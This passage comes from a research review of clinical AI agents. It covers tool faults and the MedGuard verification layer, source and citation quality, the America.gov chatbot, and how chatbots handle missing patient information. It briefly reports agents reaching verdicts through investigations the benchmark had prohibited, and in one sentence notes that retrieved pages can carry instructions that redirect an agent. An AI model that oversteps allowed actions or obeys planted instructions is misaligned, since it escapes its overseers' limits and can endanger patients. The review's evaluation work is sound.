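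Newer models can find the right data and still misread it. *PhysicianBench* (2026), a test based on real patient records, describes a case of adrenal insufficiency, in which the body makes too little of certain hormones. Claude Opus 4.6 retrieved the relevant diagnoses, prescriptions and test results. It then confused the secondary form of the disease with the primary form and recommended fludrocortisone, a drug the patient didn't need and that can raise blood pressure. It also wrote that the patient needed an urgent cardiology referral but never created the order. Errors in clinical reasoning accounted for about half of the failures across the models tested.

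MedAgentBench and FHIR-AgentBench also treat the patient record as correct, so an agent that accurately reads an outdated medication list would still pass either benchmark. *Detecting Clinical Discrepancies in Health Coaching Agents* (2026) criticizes this assumption because real records are often fragmented and out of date, and proposes checking records against what the patient reports.

### Six kinds of tool fault

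A tool can also fail while the agent is using it. *MedToolFault and MedGuard* (Zhan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) builds a test of this from MedAgentBench's tasks. MedAgentBench originally checked what an agent wrote in an order without carrying the order out. MedToolFault carries it out and then inspects the patient record, so it can detect an order that never arrived or arrived twice.

The researchers deliberately introduced six kinds of fault. The examples here apply them to the woman who asked about ibuprofen.

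| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Interface change | The server now requires the word `subject` where it used to accept `patient`, so it rejects the search for her kidney tests |
| Temporary failure | The server returns "service unavailable", but the same request would work a moment later |
| Stale or incomplete data | The search returns her creatinine from three years ago and leaves out the latest result |
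| Wrong patient | The results include another woman's creatinine |
| Conflicting sources | A temporary copy of the data has a preliminary creatinine of 0.9, while the laboratory's final result is 1.4 |
| Uncertain write | The agent orders a repeat blood test and gets a timeout message, which doesn't reveal whether the order went through |

An agent that only answers questions can encounter all of these faults except the uncertain write, which affects agents that change the record. For a question-answering agent, the most dangerous faults are probably the ones that produce no error message. If the agent used a creatinine of 0.9 instead of 1.4, the woman's estimated filtration rate would be about 67 instead of 39. The agent could then tell her that her kidneys were working reasonably well and cite a genuine blood test as evidence.

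Models rarely detect when a record belongs to the wrong patient. In *Clinical Agents Don’t Care*, six models made 1.2 million tool calls on charts, some of which had altered patient details. When a visit carried another patient's entire header, GPT-4.1 flagged the problem in only 17.4% of runs. It never flagged a one-digit change in the record number or a shifted age. The newer GPT-5-chat never identified a mismatch, though it gave no response in 12.6% of cases.

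When an agent's request to place an order times out, the error message is the same whether or not the server saved the order. If the agent tries again, the patient may get two orders, and if it doesn't, she may get none. Even a perfect model couldn't tell from the message alone whether the order was saved, so it would have to check the record again.

### What the faults did to agents

Zhan and colleagues tested nine configurations of eight open-weight models, including Qwen3-8B with and without its step-by-step reasoning mode. All the models were small, the largest having about 14 billion parameters. Each configuration attempted 255 tasks without faults and then repeated them with faults, for a total of 806 fault tests. An attempt counted as a success only if it met three conditions:

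success = correct answer AND every required change made AND no forbidden change made

Forbidden changes include writing to the wrong patient's record, placing the same order twice and placing an order that the task didn't call for.

Configurations failed 32.2% to 67.8% of the fault tests on tasks they had solved without faults. Limiting the comparison to these tasks matters because some models did poorly even without faults, with Llama-3.1-8B solving only 13.3% of the tasks. The failure rates don't measure how often agents fail in hospitals, since the researchers chose how often each fault occurred.

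A frontier model would probably recover from more of these faults without help, especially the ones that come with an error message. The study included no frontier models, so the size of that advantage is unknown.

### Checking results with MedGuard

The same study introduced MedGuard, a program that sits between the agent and its tools. When the agent requests a test result, MedGuard fetches the authoritative version and follows any links to further pages of results. It then checks the patient and the test code and keeps only final, amended or corrected results. It retries temporary failures a limited number of times and uses the server's public documentation to repair a request after an interface change.

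For writes, MedGuard lists any matching records before the agent creates a new one. If the server times out, it lists them again:

- If exactly one new matching record has appeared, it treats the write as complete.
- If none has appeared, it sends the request once more.
- If several have appeared, or the check fails, it leaves the outcome unresolved.

MedGuard raised success rates under faults by 13.7 to 46.6 percentage points on the tasks that each configuration had solved without faults. In 60 tests where the server saved an order but returned a timeout, Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode created five duplicate orders on its own, 51 when the software simply retried, and none with MedGuard.

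The table shows results for all tasks, including those the model couldn't solve even without faults. The last column counts forbidden changes in the 202 fault tests that required an action.

| Model | Success without faults | Success with faults | Success with faults and MedGuard | Tests with forbidden changes under faults, without and with MedGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.3% | 51.2% | 75.9% | 36, then 13 |
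| Ministral-3-8B | 70.2% | 47.5% | 75.6% | 73, then 48 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 59.2% | 37.5% | 46.0% | 67, then 5 |
| Phi-4-mini | 23.5% | 6.7% | 14.1% | 22, then 71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.3% | 7.6% | 13.5% | 125, then 174 |

With MedGuard, forbidden changes became more common in Phi-4-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode, the configuration with the largest gain in success. A likely explanation is that MedGuard helps more requests go through, including bad ones. It can check whether an order reached the record, but not whether the patient needed it.

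MedGuard also depends on saved records becoming visible immediately and on nobody else changing the chart. When the researchers hid a saved order from the next check, all four models they tested failed all 60 times. When another program wrote a matching order at the same moment, GPT-OSS-20B succeeded in 60 of 120 tests with MedGuard and three without it. These conditions are plausible because several people may work on a hospital chart at once.

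MedGuard's own error messages also caused problems. In tasks that used data from a second source, Qwen3.5-9B's successes under faults fell from 481 of 732 to 297. MedGuard had replaced the server's detailed errors with a general notice that verification had failed. The notice didn't identify which part of the request to fix, so the model kept repeating the same request. Forbidden changes in this test fell from 12 to zero, but that count doesn't include missing orders.

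The researchers also tested whether written instructions would work as well as MedGuard by giving some agents a checklist for verifying identities, evidence and the outcome of writes. For Ministral-3-8B, the checklist raised success under faults from 49.0% to 59.9%, while MedGuard raised it to 79.4%. The checklist did not improve success for Qwen3.5-9B or GPT-OSS-20B, but MedGuard raised it by about 20 points for both.

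MedGuard's advantage was less clear when agents only answered questions. The researchers tested 100 questions from FHIR-AgentBench under five different faults each, for a total of 500 trials. GPT-OSS-20B answered 133 correctly on its own, 175 with the checklist and 187 with MedGuard, so its best accuracy was only 37%. Qwen3.5-9B answered 89, 108 and 130 correctly under the same three conditions. The other two models showed no clear gain, and none of the four did reliably better with MedGuard than with the checklist. Good instructions may therefore provide much of the same benefit for an agent that never writes to the record.

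### Bad requests and skipped tools

Agents sometimes misuse working tools or don't call them at all. *MedCTA* (Ashraf, Jeong and colleagues, June 2026) tested 18 models on 107 tasks involving scans, tissue slides and medical documents. The agents had five tools, which could describe an image, describe one region of it, read text in it, search saved web results and do arithmetic. Clinicians checked a reference sequence of tool calls for every task.

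| Measure for GPT-5.4 | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Chose the correct next tool | 23.46 |
| Gave the tool suitable arguments | 12.61 |
| Final answer, working alone | 31.54 |
| Final answer, with the correct tools chosen for it | 49.50 |
| Final answer, looking at the image without tools | 60.74 |

GPT-5.4 had the highest final score of any model working alone, but it scored almost twice as high without tools. Across all models, 64.2% of runs included a failed tool call or a formatting error, and 99.2% used fewer calls than the reference sequence.

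One task used an abdominal CT scan showing clots in the veins that drain the intestines. GPT-5.4 added its own interpretation to the arguments of its first tool call, and the tool rejected the request. In that interpretation, the model had already mistaken the scan for one of the chest, and it answered "pulmonary embolism", a clot in the lungs. On the same task, the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B made repeated failed calls and eventually answered deep vein thrombosis, another common type of clot. In another task, GPT-5.4 compared the kidneys of normal and mutant mouse embryos without calling a tool. It wrote fluently that the mutant kidneys were smaller and less branched, but the reference answer was the opposite.

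These scores probably understate what the models can do. The software required every action in a fixed text format, and Claude Opus 4.6 gave suitable arguments less than 1% of the time, even though its final score of 31.32 nearly matched GPT-5.4's. That looks more like a poor fit with the format than an inability to use tools. Using fewer calls than the reference isn't always a mistake, since a capable model may not need a tool to describe an image it can already see. Many of the tasks came from research figures rather than patients' questions, and OpenAI has since released several stronger models. Still, the result is another reason to compare an agent with its own base model.

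### Deciding when to trust a tool

Even when a tool call works, the agent has to judge the result, and it can defer to a tool that is wrong or overrule one that is right. *Mind the Tool Failures* (Gan, Pan and colleagues, May 2026) studied this problem with six programs that look for disease on chest X-rays. Each program caught some cases that the others missed, so always relying on the best one or following the majority would discard useful information.

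They trained a model to consult several programs and estimate the probability p that the disease is present. The main part of its reward is:

reward = 1 − (p − y)²

Here y is 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it isn't. The model also gains 0.1 if it is right when most of the tools are wrong, and loses 0.1 if it is wrong when most are right.

Suppose most of the tools find no pneumonia, but the model estimates a probability of 0.8. If the patient has pneumonia, the model scores 0.96 plus the 0.1 bonus, or 1.06, whereas agreeing with the tools by estimating 0.2 would have scored 0.36. If the patient doesn't have pneumonia, the model scores 0.36 minus the 0.1 penalty, or 0.26, whereas agreeing with the tools would have scored 0.96. The model therefore can't do well by always following the tools or always contradicting them.

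The trained model averaged 82.2% accuracy across six sets of X-rays, compared with 74.7% for the best single tool and 77.6% for a majority vote. Removing the bonus and penalty lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points in a comparison on three of the sets.

Without such training, a model may judge tool responses by how convincing they sound. *Which Tool Response Should I Trust?* (Huai, Yang and Li, 2026) examined cases where two X-ray tools disagreed and at least one was right. Untrained methods chose the correct response 46.6% to 57.5% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. In one case, an agent accepted a wrong answer with a detailed explanation over a correct answer with none. Training raised the rate only to 63.8%.

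Both studies used image-reading programs, which are fallible models. A calculator that applies a published formula deserves more trust. If its result is unexpected, an agent should usually recheck the inputs before rejecting it. But the faulty opioid converter described earlier shows that an agent shouldn't accept every calculator's output.

### Safeguards in the software

Developers can prevent some of these errors by giving tools typed inputs, which accept only arguments of a specified form. For example, a record search might accept only a patient identifier that came from an earlier lookup. This doesn't help if the agent ignores the rejection, as GPT-5.4 did with the abdominal scan. The harness could block the final answer until the agent has corrected the call or acknowledged that it couldn't get the evidence.

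The software should also check returned data before the model uses it. Comparing the patient identifier, test code, unit and status with the request takes only a few lines of code, and the results on altered charts suggest that models can't do this reliably themselves. *Large Language Models in Clinical Neurology* also recommends using fixed rules to check patient identifiers. Checking dates requires more judgement, so clinicians have to set the limits. An eight-month-old creatinine result may be acceptable for a healthy person but too old for a woman who has just started a diuretic.

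When a check fails, the model needs the specific reason to repair its request. The user also needs to be told about the failure, because "I couldn't open your latest kidney test" leads to a different decision from "I found no kidney problems". *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, argues that the central question for clinical use is whether an agent "fails detectably and recoverably" when information is missing, contradictory or wrong.

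An audit log should record each request, its arguments, the result, any retries and any case where the agent overruled a tool. If a hospital later discovers that a tool was faulty, it can use the log to find the patients whose answers depended on that tool. Correct answers should be audited too. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and Xue, 2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 real patient cases and found that up to one in five correct verdicts relied on an investigation that the case authors had prohibited. The log will contain private health information, so it needs the same protection as the patient record.

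## Citations and the quality of sources

Even with working tools and the right patient's record, an agent takes most of its medical advice from published text. It links to that text so readers can check it, but they rarely do, according to *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026). A link can therefore make a wrong answer more convincing.

### Four questions about a link

Suppose an agent tells the 74-year-old woman that she can take ibuprofen for a few days with her blood-pressure tablets, and links to a page about back pain on the website of a company that sells painkillers. The page recommends ibuprofen to healthy adults and doesn't mention blood-pressure tablets. The company wrote the page years ago and has since added a kidney warning to its packets.

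- **Does the source exist?** Yes. The link works, and a quick check would find nothing wrong.
- **Does it support the statement?** No. The page has nothing about taking ibuprofen with her tablets.
- **Is it good evidence?** No. The company profits from selling the drug, and the page cites no studies.
- **Is it current?** No. The page is older than the company's own warning.

A source can also fail just one of these tests. If the company had claimed on its page that ibuprofen was safe with her tablets, the page would have fully supported the agent's statement, but the advice would still have been dangerous.

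*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an October 2026 article on health misinformation, draws a similar distinction, warning that a list of links often shows only that the sources exist, and sometimes does not show even that.

Invented references are still a problem. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* reports that GPT-5 outscored senior residents on an orthopaedic exam, but a third of its references were fabricated or misrepresented, for correct answers as well as wrong ones. In *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models on the AAP in-service examination*, about 62% of GPT-5's citations to journal articles were fully accurate, compared with 36% of its citations to books. Agents that search before they write mostly avoid inventing sources, because their links come from search results rather than from the model's memory, but they can still misrepresent what they found.

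### Checking whether a source supports a statement

To check whether the cited sources support an answer, an evaluator first splits the answer into separate statements. "Ibuprofen can raise your blood pressure and harm your kidneys" becomes two statements, because a page might support one and not the other. Software then downloads each cited page, and a person or an LLM judge decides whether it supports the statement. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* argues that RAG systems need this kind of check too.

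Two measures summarize the results:

citation precision = citations that support their statement / all citations

citation recall = statements that their citations fully support / all statements that need a source

Suppose an answer makes five factual statements. Four of them have one link each, and three of those links support their statements. Precision is 3/4, or 75%, and recall is 3/5, or 60%. An agent could get perfect precision by citing a source for one easy statement and nothing else, so evaluators need both measures. (The precision and recall that Kim and colleagues reported for GPT-4o measured something else, namely which of the retrieved passages it chose to cite.)

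The best-known medical test of this kind is SourceCheckup, which Kevin Wu and colleagues at Stanford University developed. The team describes the first version in Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024). The software generated 1,200 questions from the Mayo Clinic's pages for patients, UpToDate's articles for physicians, and a Reddit forum where people ask doctors questions. Five leading models answered with references, and GPT-4 then judged more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. On a sample that physicians also reviewed, GPT-4 agreed with their consensus more often than the physicians agreed with one another.

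Four of the five models produced many links that didn't work. The exception was GPT-4 with web search, but up to 30% of its statements had no support in any source it provided, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. These statements were probably concentrated in certain answers. If they had been spread at random, only 17% of answers with five statements would have been fully supported, but about half of GPT-4's answers were. Gemini Pro did worst, with as few as 10% of its answers fully supported.

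In one answer, GPT-4 stated that the criteria for gambling addiction apply equally well to everyone, but the source it cited concluded the opposite. In another, it recommended 360 joules for an older type of defibrillator and cited a page that covered only the newer type. 360 joules is the standard setting for the older type, so the recommendation was correct even though the cited page didn't support it.

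The results were worst for questions from Reddit, where GPT-4's sources fully supported only 30% of its answers, even with web search. These questions are the closest to what members of the public ask, and the people who ask them are the least able to notice a bad source.

The final version of the study appeared in the journal *Nature Communications* in 2025. By then, the models it tested were already old.

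### Results for newer systems

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as research agents on 130 questions, most of them unrelated to medicine. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. But the page supported the facts in the sentence citing it only 39% to 77% of the time, with Claude Opus 4.5 doing best.

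When the researchers raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported the agent's claims fell from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4. An agent that needs a long search to find an obscure fact may lose track of which page contained it. The method may exaggerate the decline, because it checked each citation against all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage.

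In a much larger test, Seo and colleagues gave ten models with web search 11,200 real questions from 28 online communities, covering medicine, law, programming and other fields. An LLM judge compared 761,495 citations with the pages they linked to and scored each from 1 to 5 for faithfulness. Of these, 30.6% scored 1 or 2, usually because the page contained nothing like the claim. That share ranged from 12.3% to 44.9% across models.

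Neither study isolates medical questions. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does, but without web search. It tests a stricter form of citation, in which the model copies the supporting words from the source so that a busy clinician doesn't have to open it. Fourteen models answered 222 questions from four US guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. Ordinary software checked that each quotation appeared in the guideline, and an LLM judge decided whether the quotation alone supported every detail of the statement. The judge then searched the rest of the text the model had read for any missing support.

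| Model | Statements with an accurate quotation | Quotation fully supports the statement | Full support in the quotation or elsewhere in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

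Claude Opus 5 copied text almost perfectly, but its quotations were often too short. For example, it wrote that a pregnant patient should hear about taking low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks to prevent pre-eclampsia, but the quotation covered only the dose and the purpose, not the 12 weeks. Its sentences were also longer than GPT-5.4's, which explains part of the gap between the two models. Most models improved when the researchers told them to quote support for every point.

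Across all the models, the judge found only two contradictions among 7,049 statements with quotations. Some partial failures could still mislead a clinician, because the model had turned "should" into "must" or extended advice for people with diabetes to everyone. Claude Opus 5 made such changes in 49 of its 645 quoted statements.

The definition of support differs so much between these studies that they can't show whether citations have improved since 2024.

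| Study | Systems | What counts as support | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | GPT-4 with web search | Any source in the answer supports the statement | About 70% |
| Seo and colleagues | Ten models with web search | The sentence scores at least 3 out of 5 for faithfulness to the cited page | 55% to 88% |
| Onweller and colleagues | 11 research agents | The cited page supports the facts in the sentence | 39% to 77% |
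| Zhang and colleagues | 14 models with four guidelines | The quotation alone supports every detail | 13% to 78% |

None of the four studies covers the latest models. Zhang and colleagues' test was also easy in an important respect, because the guidelines always contained the answer.

### Weak, outdated and false sources

A statement can match its source and still be wrong because the source is wrong. Seo and colleagues also judged whether each source was suitable for the topic. Blogs and social media accounted for 29.2% of citations, company websites for 21.1%, official institutions for 17.5%, and research papers for 8.8%. The judge rated 27.1% of citations unsuitable. The rate was nearly twice as high in fields where bad advice does the most harm, such as health and finance, partly because the scoring sets a higher standard for sources in those fields.

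The models that chose better sources often represented them less faithfully. GPT-5 used unsuitable sources for only 8.0% of its citations but misrepresented the source in 42.3%. Claude Haiku used unsuitable sources for 30.1% and misrepresented the source in 12.3%. Across all citations, the two problems occurred roughly independently, so only about half of the citations had neither problem.

The best evidence that source choice affects accuracy is a controlled experiment in neurology. In March 2025, Masanneck, in *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting*, put 130 questions to three versions of Perplexity, an AI search engine. Each version answered every question four times with access to the whole web and four times with access to only two websites, those of the American Academy of Neurology and its journals. Neurologists scored the answers without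 knowing which system had produced them.

Restricting the search raised the share of correct answers from 60% to 78% for the basic version, and from 80% to 88% and 81% to 89% for the two stronger ones. OpenEvidence, which searches only medical literature, scored 82%. Among the basic version's answers, those that cited at least one news site, blog or general health portal had half the odds of a higher rating. But the questions came from the academy's own guidelines, so the two permitted sites were almost certain to contain the answers. The gain from restricting the search would be smaller, or might disappear, for questions that the sites don't cover.

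Good sources can also go out of date. Zhang and colleagues' corpus includes a 2019 guideline on preventing heart disease and a 2026 guideline on cholesterol, both of which give advice on statins. A model could quote the 2019 text word for word, pass every check that the source supports its answer, and still give advice that the newer guideline has replaced. A developer who adds new guidelines without removing or labelling the old ones creates this problem throughout the corpus.

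Journals sometimes retract papers for fraud or serious error, but copies remain online, and an agent may find one without a retraction notice. The best-known case is the 1998 paper in *The Lancet* that linked the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism. The journal did not retract it until 2010, so for 12 years a search could have returned it as an ordinary article from a leading journal.

Preprints are papers that researchers post before peer review. Some are sound and contain the newest evidence available, but others change substantially or never pass review. An agent that cites a preprint should at least tell the reader that it is one.

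Models also tend to overstate early results. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, GPT and Gemini drafted updates to a guideline on peripheral T-cell lymphoma, a blood cancer. Reviewers found 62 errors in GPT's drafts and 36 in Gemini's. GPT took the wrong data from studies 15 times and invented 12 studies. Gemini often presented early-phase trials as though they had established standard care. A model may accurately report the numbers from a real, recent trial, but early trials are usually too small to show that a treatment should become routine.

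Some false information comes from outside the medical literature. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports on a January study in *The Lancet* that tested general-purpose chatbots with fabricated medical claims. The best chatbot treated more than 10% of the claims as true, and the worst more than half. Companies have since updated many of these models.

An agent needs to recognize when the documents it has retrieved are inadequate. Ngo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *MedRGB*, test this by adding material to four existing sets of medical questions. The ibuprofen question shows what each kind of test demands:

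- **Sufficiency:** The documents discuss back pain but not drug interactions. The model should recognize that they don't contain the answer.
- **Integration:** One document covers ibuprofen with lisinopril, and another covers ibuprofen with diuretics. The model has to combine them to see the full danger to her kidneys.
- **Robustness:** One document falsely claims that ibuprofen protects the kidneys. The model should reject the claim rather than repeat it with a citation.

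Ngo and colleagues found that both commercial and open models had limited ability to handle irrelevant or false documents. An ordinary accuracy test can miss this weakness because it combines results from questions with good documents and questions with bad ones. Text on a retrieved page can also misdirect an agent by giving it instructions instead of facts.

### A chatbot limited to government sources

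On September 29, 2026, the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot for the public advertised as giving "simple answers only from official government sources". Its health answers cite agencies under US health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., including the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). On launch day, Kennedy told a summit that AI could give patients a better-informed second opinion than any doctor in the country.

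In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* (Gounder, 2026), Céline Gounder, an infectious disease specialist, tested the chatbot for CBS News with 37 questions on autism, vaccines and other subjects. She found that it got some things right and others wrong. Thirty-seven questions from one physician can't establish how often the chatbot is wrong about ordinary health problems. Its design matters more here, because it makes every answer depend on what government agencies publish.

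Those agencies have published poor evidence on at least one of Gounder's topics. In November 2025, the CDC changed its website to suggest that vaccines may cause autism, according to Techdirt's sharply critical article *Clown Show* (2025). Large studies in several countries have found no such link. Seitz and Armour (2026) report in *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* that Kennedy's own research had produced no evidence of a link by August 2026, although the administration was already changing its childhood vaccine policy.

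If an agent repeated what the revised CDC page says and linked to it, the citation would pass three of the four tests, because the source exists, supports the statement and is current. It would fail only the test of whether the source is good evidence, but an automatic check like SourceCheckup would still count it as a success. An agent that can also search medical journals has a better chance of finding the studies that contradict the page.

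Official sources don't always favour the government in power. *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the chatbot, America.gov, at first contradicted President Trump's false claim that he won the 2020 election. By October 1, it had stopped answering some political questions, though it still corrected other claims of his. The official record of the election is unlikely to have changed in two days, so the operators probably changed the chatbot's instructions or filters. A reader who checked only the sources could not detect such a change.

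Restricting the search to government sources would probably help with the ibuprofen question. The search could then return the official label but not the painkiller company's page.

### Remedies and their costs

Developers can limit an agent to a curated corpus or a list of approved sites, as Masanneck did, but the agent then has less information to draw on. A neurology site has little about kidneys, and an agent limited to American sites may give a patient in Italy the wrong brand names. The list also reflects its compilers' judgement about which institutions to trust, which can become outdated if nobody updates the list.

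*Enhancing Large Language Models for Improved Accuracy and Safety* (2025) describes Med-RISE, a system that filters its sources in several ways. Its stored corpus includes textbooks, guidelines, Wikipedia and 60,000 research papers. The papers were published from 2015 to 2024 in journals with high citation rates, and each has at least 50 citations. Med-RISE also searches the web, but only 200 approved sites. With Med-RISE, GPT-4's accuracy on 800 multiple-choice questions rose from 67.9% to 80.8%. The study doesn't show how much the filters contributed, because Med-RISE also rewrites questions and checks its claims, and the filtered corpus wasn't compared with an unfiltered one.

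Requiring 50 citations excludes nearly every first report of a new side effect, because a paper usually takes years to collect that many. A journal's reputation doesn't guarantee the quality of each study, as the retracted vaccine paper shows. The team updates the stored corpus once a year, so it could lack a new drug warning for months. Med-RISE compensates by preferring the web result when it disagrees with the corpus. But the CDC is on its list of approved sites, so this preference could also replace an accurate older source with the CDC's revised page on autism.

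Grading evidence is more precise than judging a source by its publisher. Under GRADE, a system many guideline panels use, evidence from randomized trials starts at high certainty and evidence from observational studies starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for problems such as bias or inconsistent results, or raise it for strengths such as a very large effect. An agent could use these ratings to rank its sources or to word its answer more cautiously.

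A strict minimum grade would be risky, however, because trials are often too short or too small to detect rare harms. Much of the evidence on taking ibuprofen with an ACE inhibitor and a diuretic comes from patient records, so a filter that kept only randomized trials would keep the evidence that ibuprofen relieves pain but discard much of the evidence that it can damage her kidneys. Medical writing already emphasizes the benefits of drugs over their harms, and such a filter would worsen that imbalance.

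Date filters have a similar problem. Doctors have known about ibuprofen's effects on the kidneys for decades, so a search limited to the past five years could miss the main studies. For guidelines, a safer approach is to record which document replaces which and withhold the old version unless the user asks how the advice has changed. Someone has to maintain those records, because a new guideline may replace only part of an old one.

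Of the ways to filter sources, checking for retractions excludes the fewest papers. PubMed labels retracted papers, and the Retraction Watch database lists them across journals, so software can look up each paper before the agent cites it. The check can't catch a flawed paper that the journal hasn't retracted yet. It also misses reviews and guidelines that relied on a retracted paper, unless the software also checks their references.

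Most of the lost coverage comes from excluding sources outright. An agent could instead keep weaker sources, rank them lower, and show each source's date and type beside its link. That would let a physician judge an early trial for herself, but it would help a patient less if he doesn't know why the type of study matters.

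## Missing information, uncertainty and referral in conversation

Even a current, reliable source about ibuprofen contains no information about the person asking. At each turn of a conversation, an agent can answer, ask the user a question, look something up, or refer the user to a clinician.

The choice depends mainly on whether another fact could change the advice. If the 74-year-old woman has already mentioned lisinopril and a diuretic, the agent can warn her straight away, because even a normal kidney test wouldn't remove the risk. If she has mentioned only "blood pressure tablets", it should check her record for their names or, if it has no record, ask her. Referral makes sense when the agent can't answer safely, or when time matters. Someone who has taken ibuprofen with these tablets for a week and has hardly passed urine since yesterday needs urgent care, and more questions would only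 delay it.

An agent that never asks questions can give an answer that is correct in general but wrong for the person reading it. Suppose 100 people send the ibuprofen message, and the drug would be dangerous for ten of them. If the agent replies that a few days of ibuprofen is fine for most adults, 90 people get good advice, but the other ten are at risk. If it sends everyone to a doctor, it protects those ten but causes 90 needless appointments. Suppose instead that it first asks about age, kidney disease and the names of the tablets, and the replies lead it to refer nine of the ten to a doctor, along with five of the other 90. One person still gets dangerous advice, and five make an unnecessary appointment. Knowing more about ibuprofen wouldn't let the agent tell these people apart without asking, because all 100 messages were identical.

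*The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), an editorial in the journal *eClinicalMedicine*, describes a real case of this error. Chatbots suggested that a user's heartburn was probably harmless without considering their history. Heartburn is usually harmless, but a heart attack can feel much the same.

### Exam cases in which the model has to ask

*AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that turns written medical cases into simulated consultations. The cases come from MedQA exam questions, hospital records and published case challenges. Each consultation uses four language models. The model under test plays the doctor. A second plays the patient and is given only the symptoms and history, a third returns examination findings and test results when the doctor requests them, and a fourth compares the doctor's diagnosis with the correct one. The doctor gets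 20 exchanges before it has to give a diagnosis.

In a simulated consultation, the woman from the exam version of the ibuprofen question might say only that she feels tired and her ankles are swollen. The doctor model would have to ask about her medicines to find out about the new painkiller, and order a test to get her creatinine level.

This change made the exam cases much harder. In some settings, the model's accuracy fell to less than a tenth of its accuracy on the original questions.

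| Model playing the doctor | Cases from MedQA | Cases from hospital records |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.1% | 42.9% |
| GPT-4 | 51.6% | 34.0% |
| GPT-4o | 34.2% | 24.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 19.0% | 8.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.5% | 13.5% |

The other six models were GPT-3.5, Mixtral-8x7B and four models with extra medical training. One of those four, OpenBioLLM-70B, came second on the MedQA cases with 58.3%. A model's score on the ordinary exam only weakly predicted its score in the consultations.

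When Schmidgall and colleagues cut the limit on exchanges from 20 to 10, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 52% to 25%, probably because it had to guess before it had the main facts. Raising the limit from 20 to 30 lowered accuracy slightly, perhaps because a longer conversation is harder to process.

Some of the difficulty comes from the simulation. Three physicians who worked under the same rules averaged 54%, although that figure is very uncertain with so few people. GPT-4 scored 52% when another copy of GPT-4 played the patient and 46% when Mixtral did, so the score partly depends on how informative the simulated patient is.

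All 11 models date from 2024 or earlier. The newer Llama-4 did about as well as GPT-4 in the similar test with simulated patients described earlier. Today's leading models are considerably stronger than Llama-4 and would probably do better. Developers can also design an agent to ask for missing information. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested one such agent, Google's AMIE, with clinic patients. AMIE keeps a running list of missing information and asks the patient about it. It then summarizes its understanding and lets the patient correct the summary before suggesting possible diagnoses.

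### Members of the public using chatbots

Real users forget things, misunderstand questions and ignore good advice. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in a randomized experiment with 1,298 adults in the UK, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday health problems and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the medical conditions that could explain each scenario. Participants read a scenario as though it were happening to them, chose a level of care and named the conditions behind their choice. Most did this for two scenarios.

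The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, and collected 600 responses from each group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most chose a search engine or went directly to a site they trusted, usually the National Health Service website.

The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the three models, with no person involved.

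| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named a relevant condition while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants who used a chatbot named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one, so if a third of chatbot users had done so, about 47% of the control group would have. Chatbot users chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group.

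Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information that the model needed. In seven of those, the participant supplied more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. The models also made mistakes. In one conversation, a model recommended calling a partial US phone number and then the Australian emergency number, although the participant was in the UK.

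The larger drop came after the model had named a relevant condition. Models did this in about two-thirds of conversations, but only about a third of participants included one in their final answer. A typical conversation included 2.2 possible conditions, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions that participants then listed, 39% were correct, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random. If a chatbot lists several possibilities without making clear which matters most, the user has to make that difficult judgment, often without the medical knowledge it requires.

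The gap between models and users is smaller for deciding where to seek care, the decision that matters most in practice. The models alone chose correctly only 56.3% of the time on average, and Llama 3's lead over the people using it wasn't statistically significant. Better communication couldn't have improved users' choices much, because the models' own advice was often wrong.

Command R+ is the most relevant of the three models to agents because it searches the internet before it answers. It named a relevant condition in conversation more often than the other two, yet its users listed the fewest relevant conditions on average.

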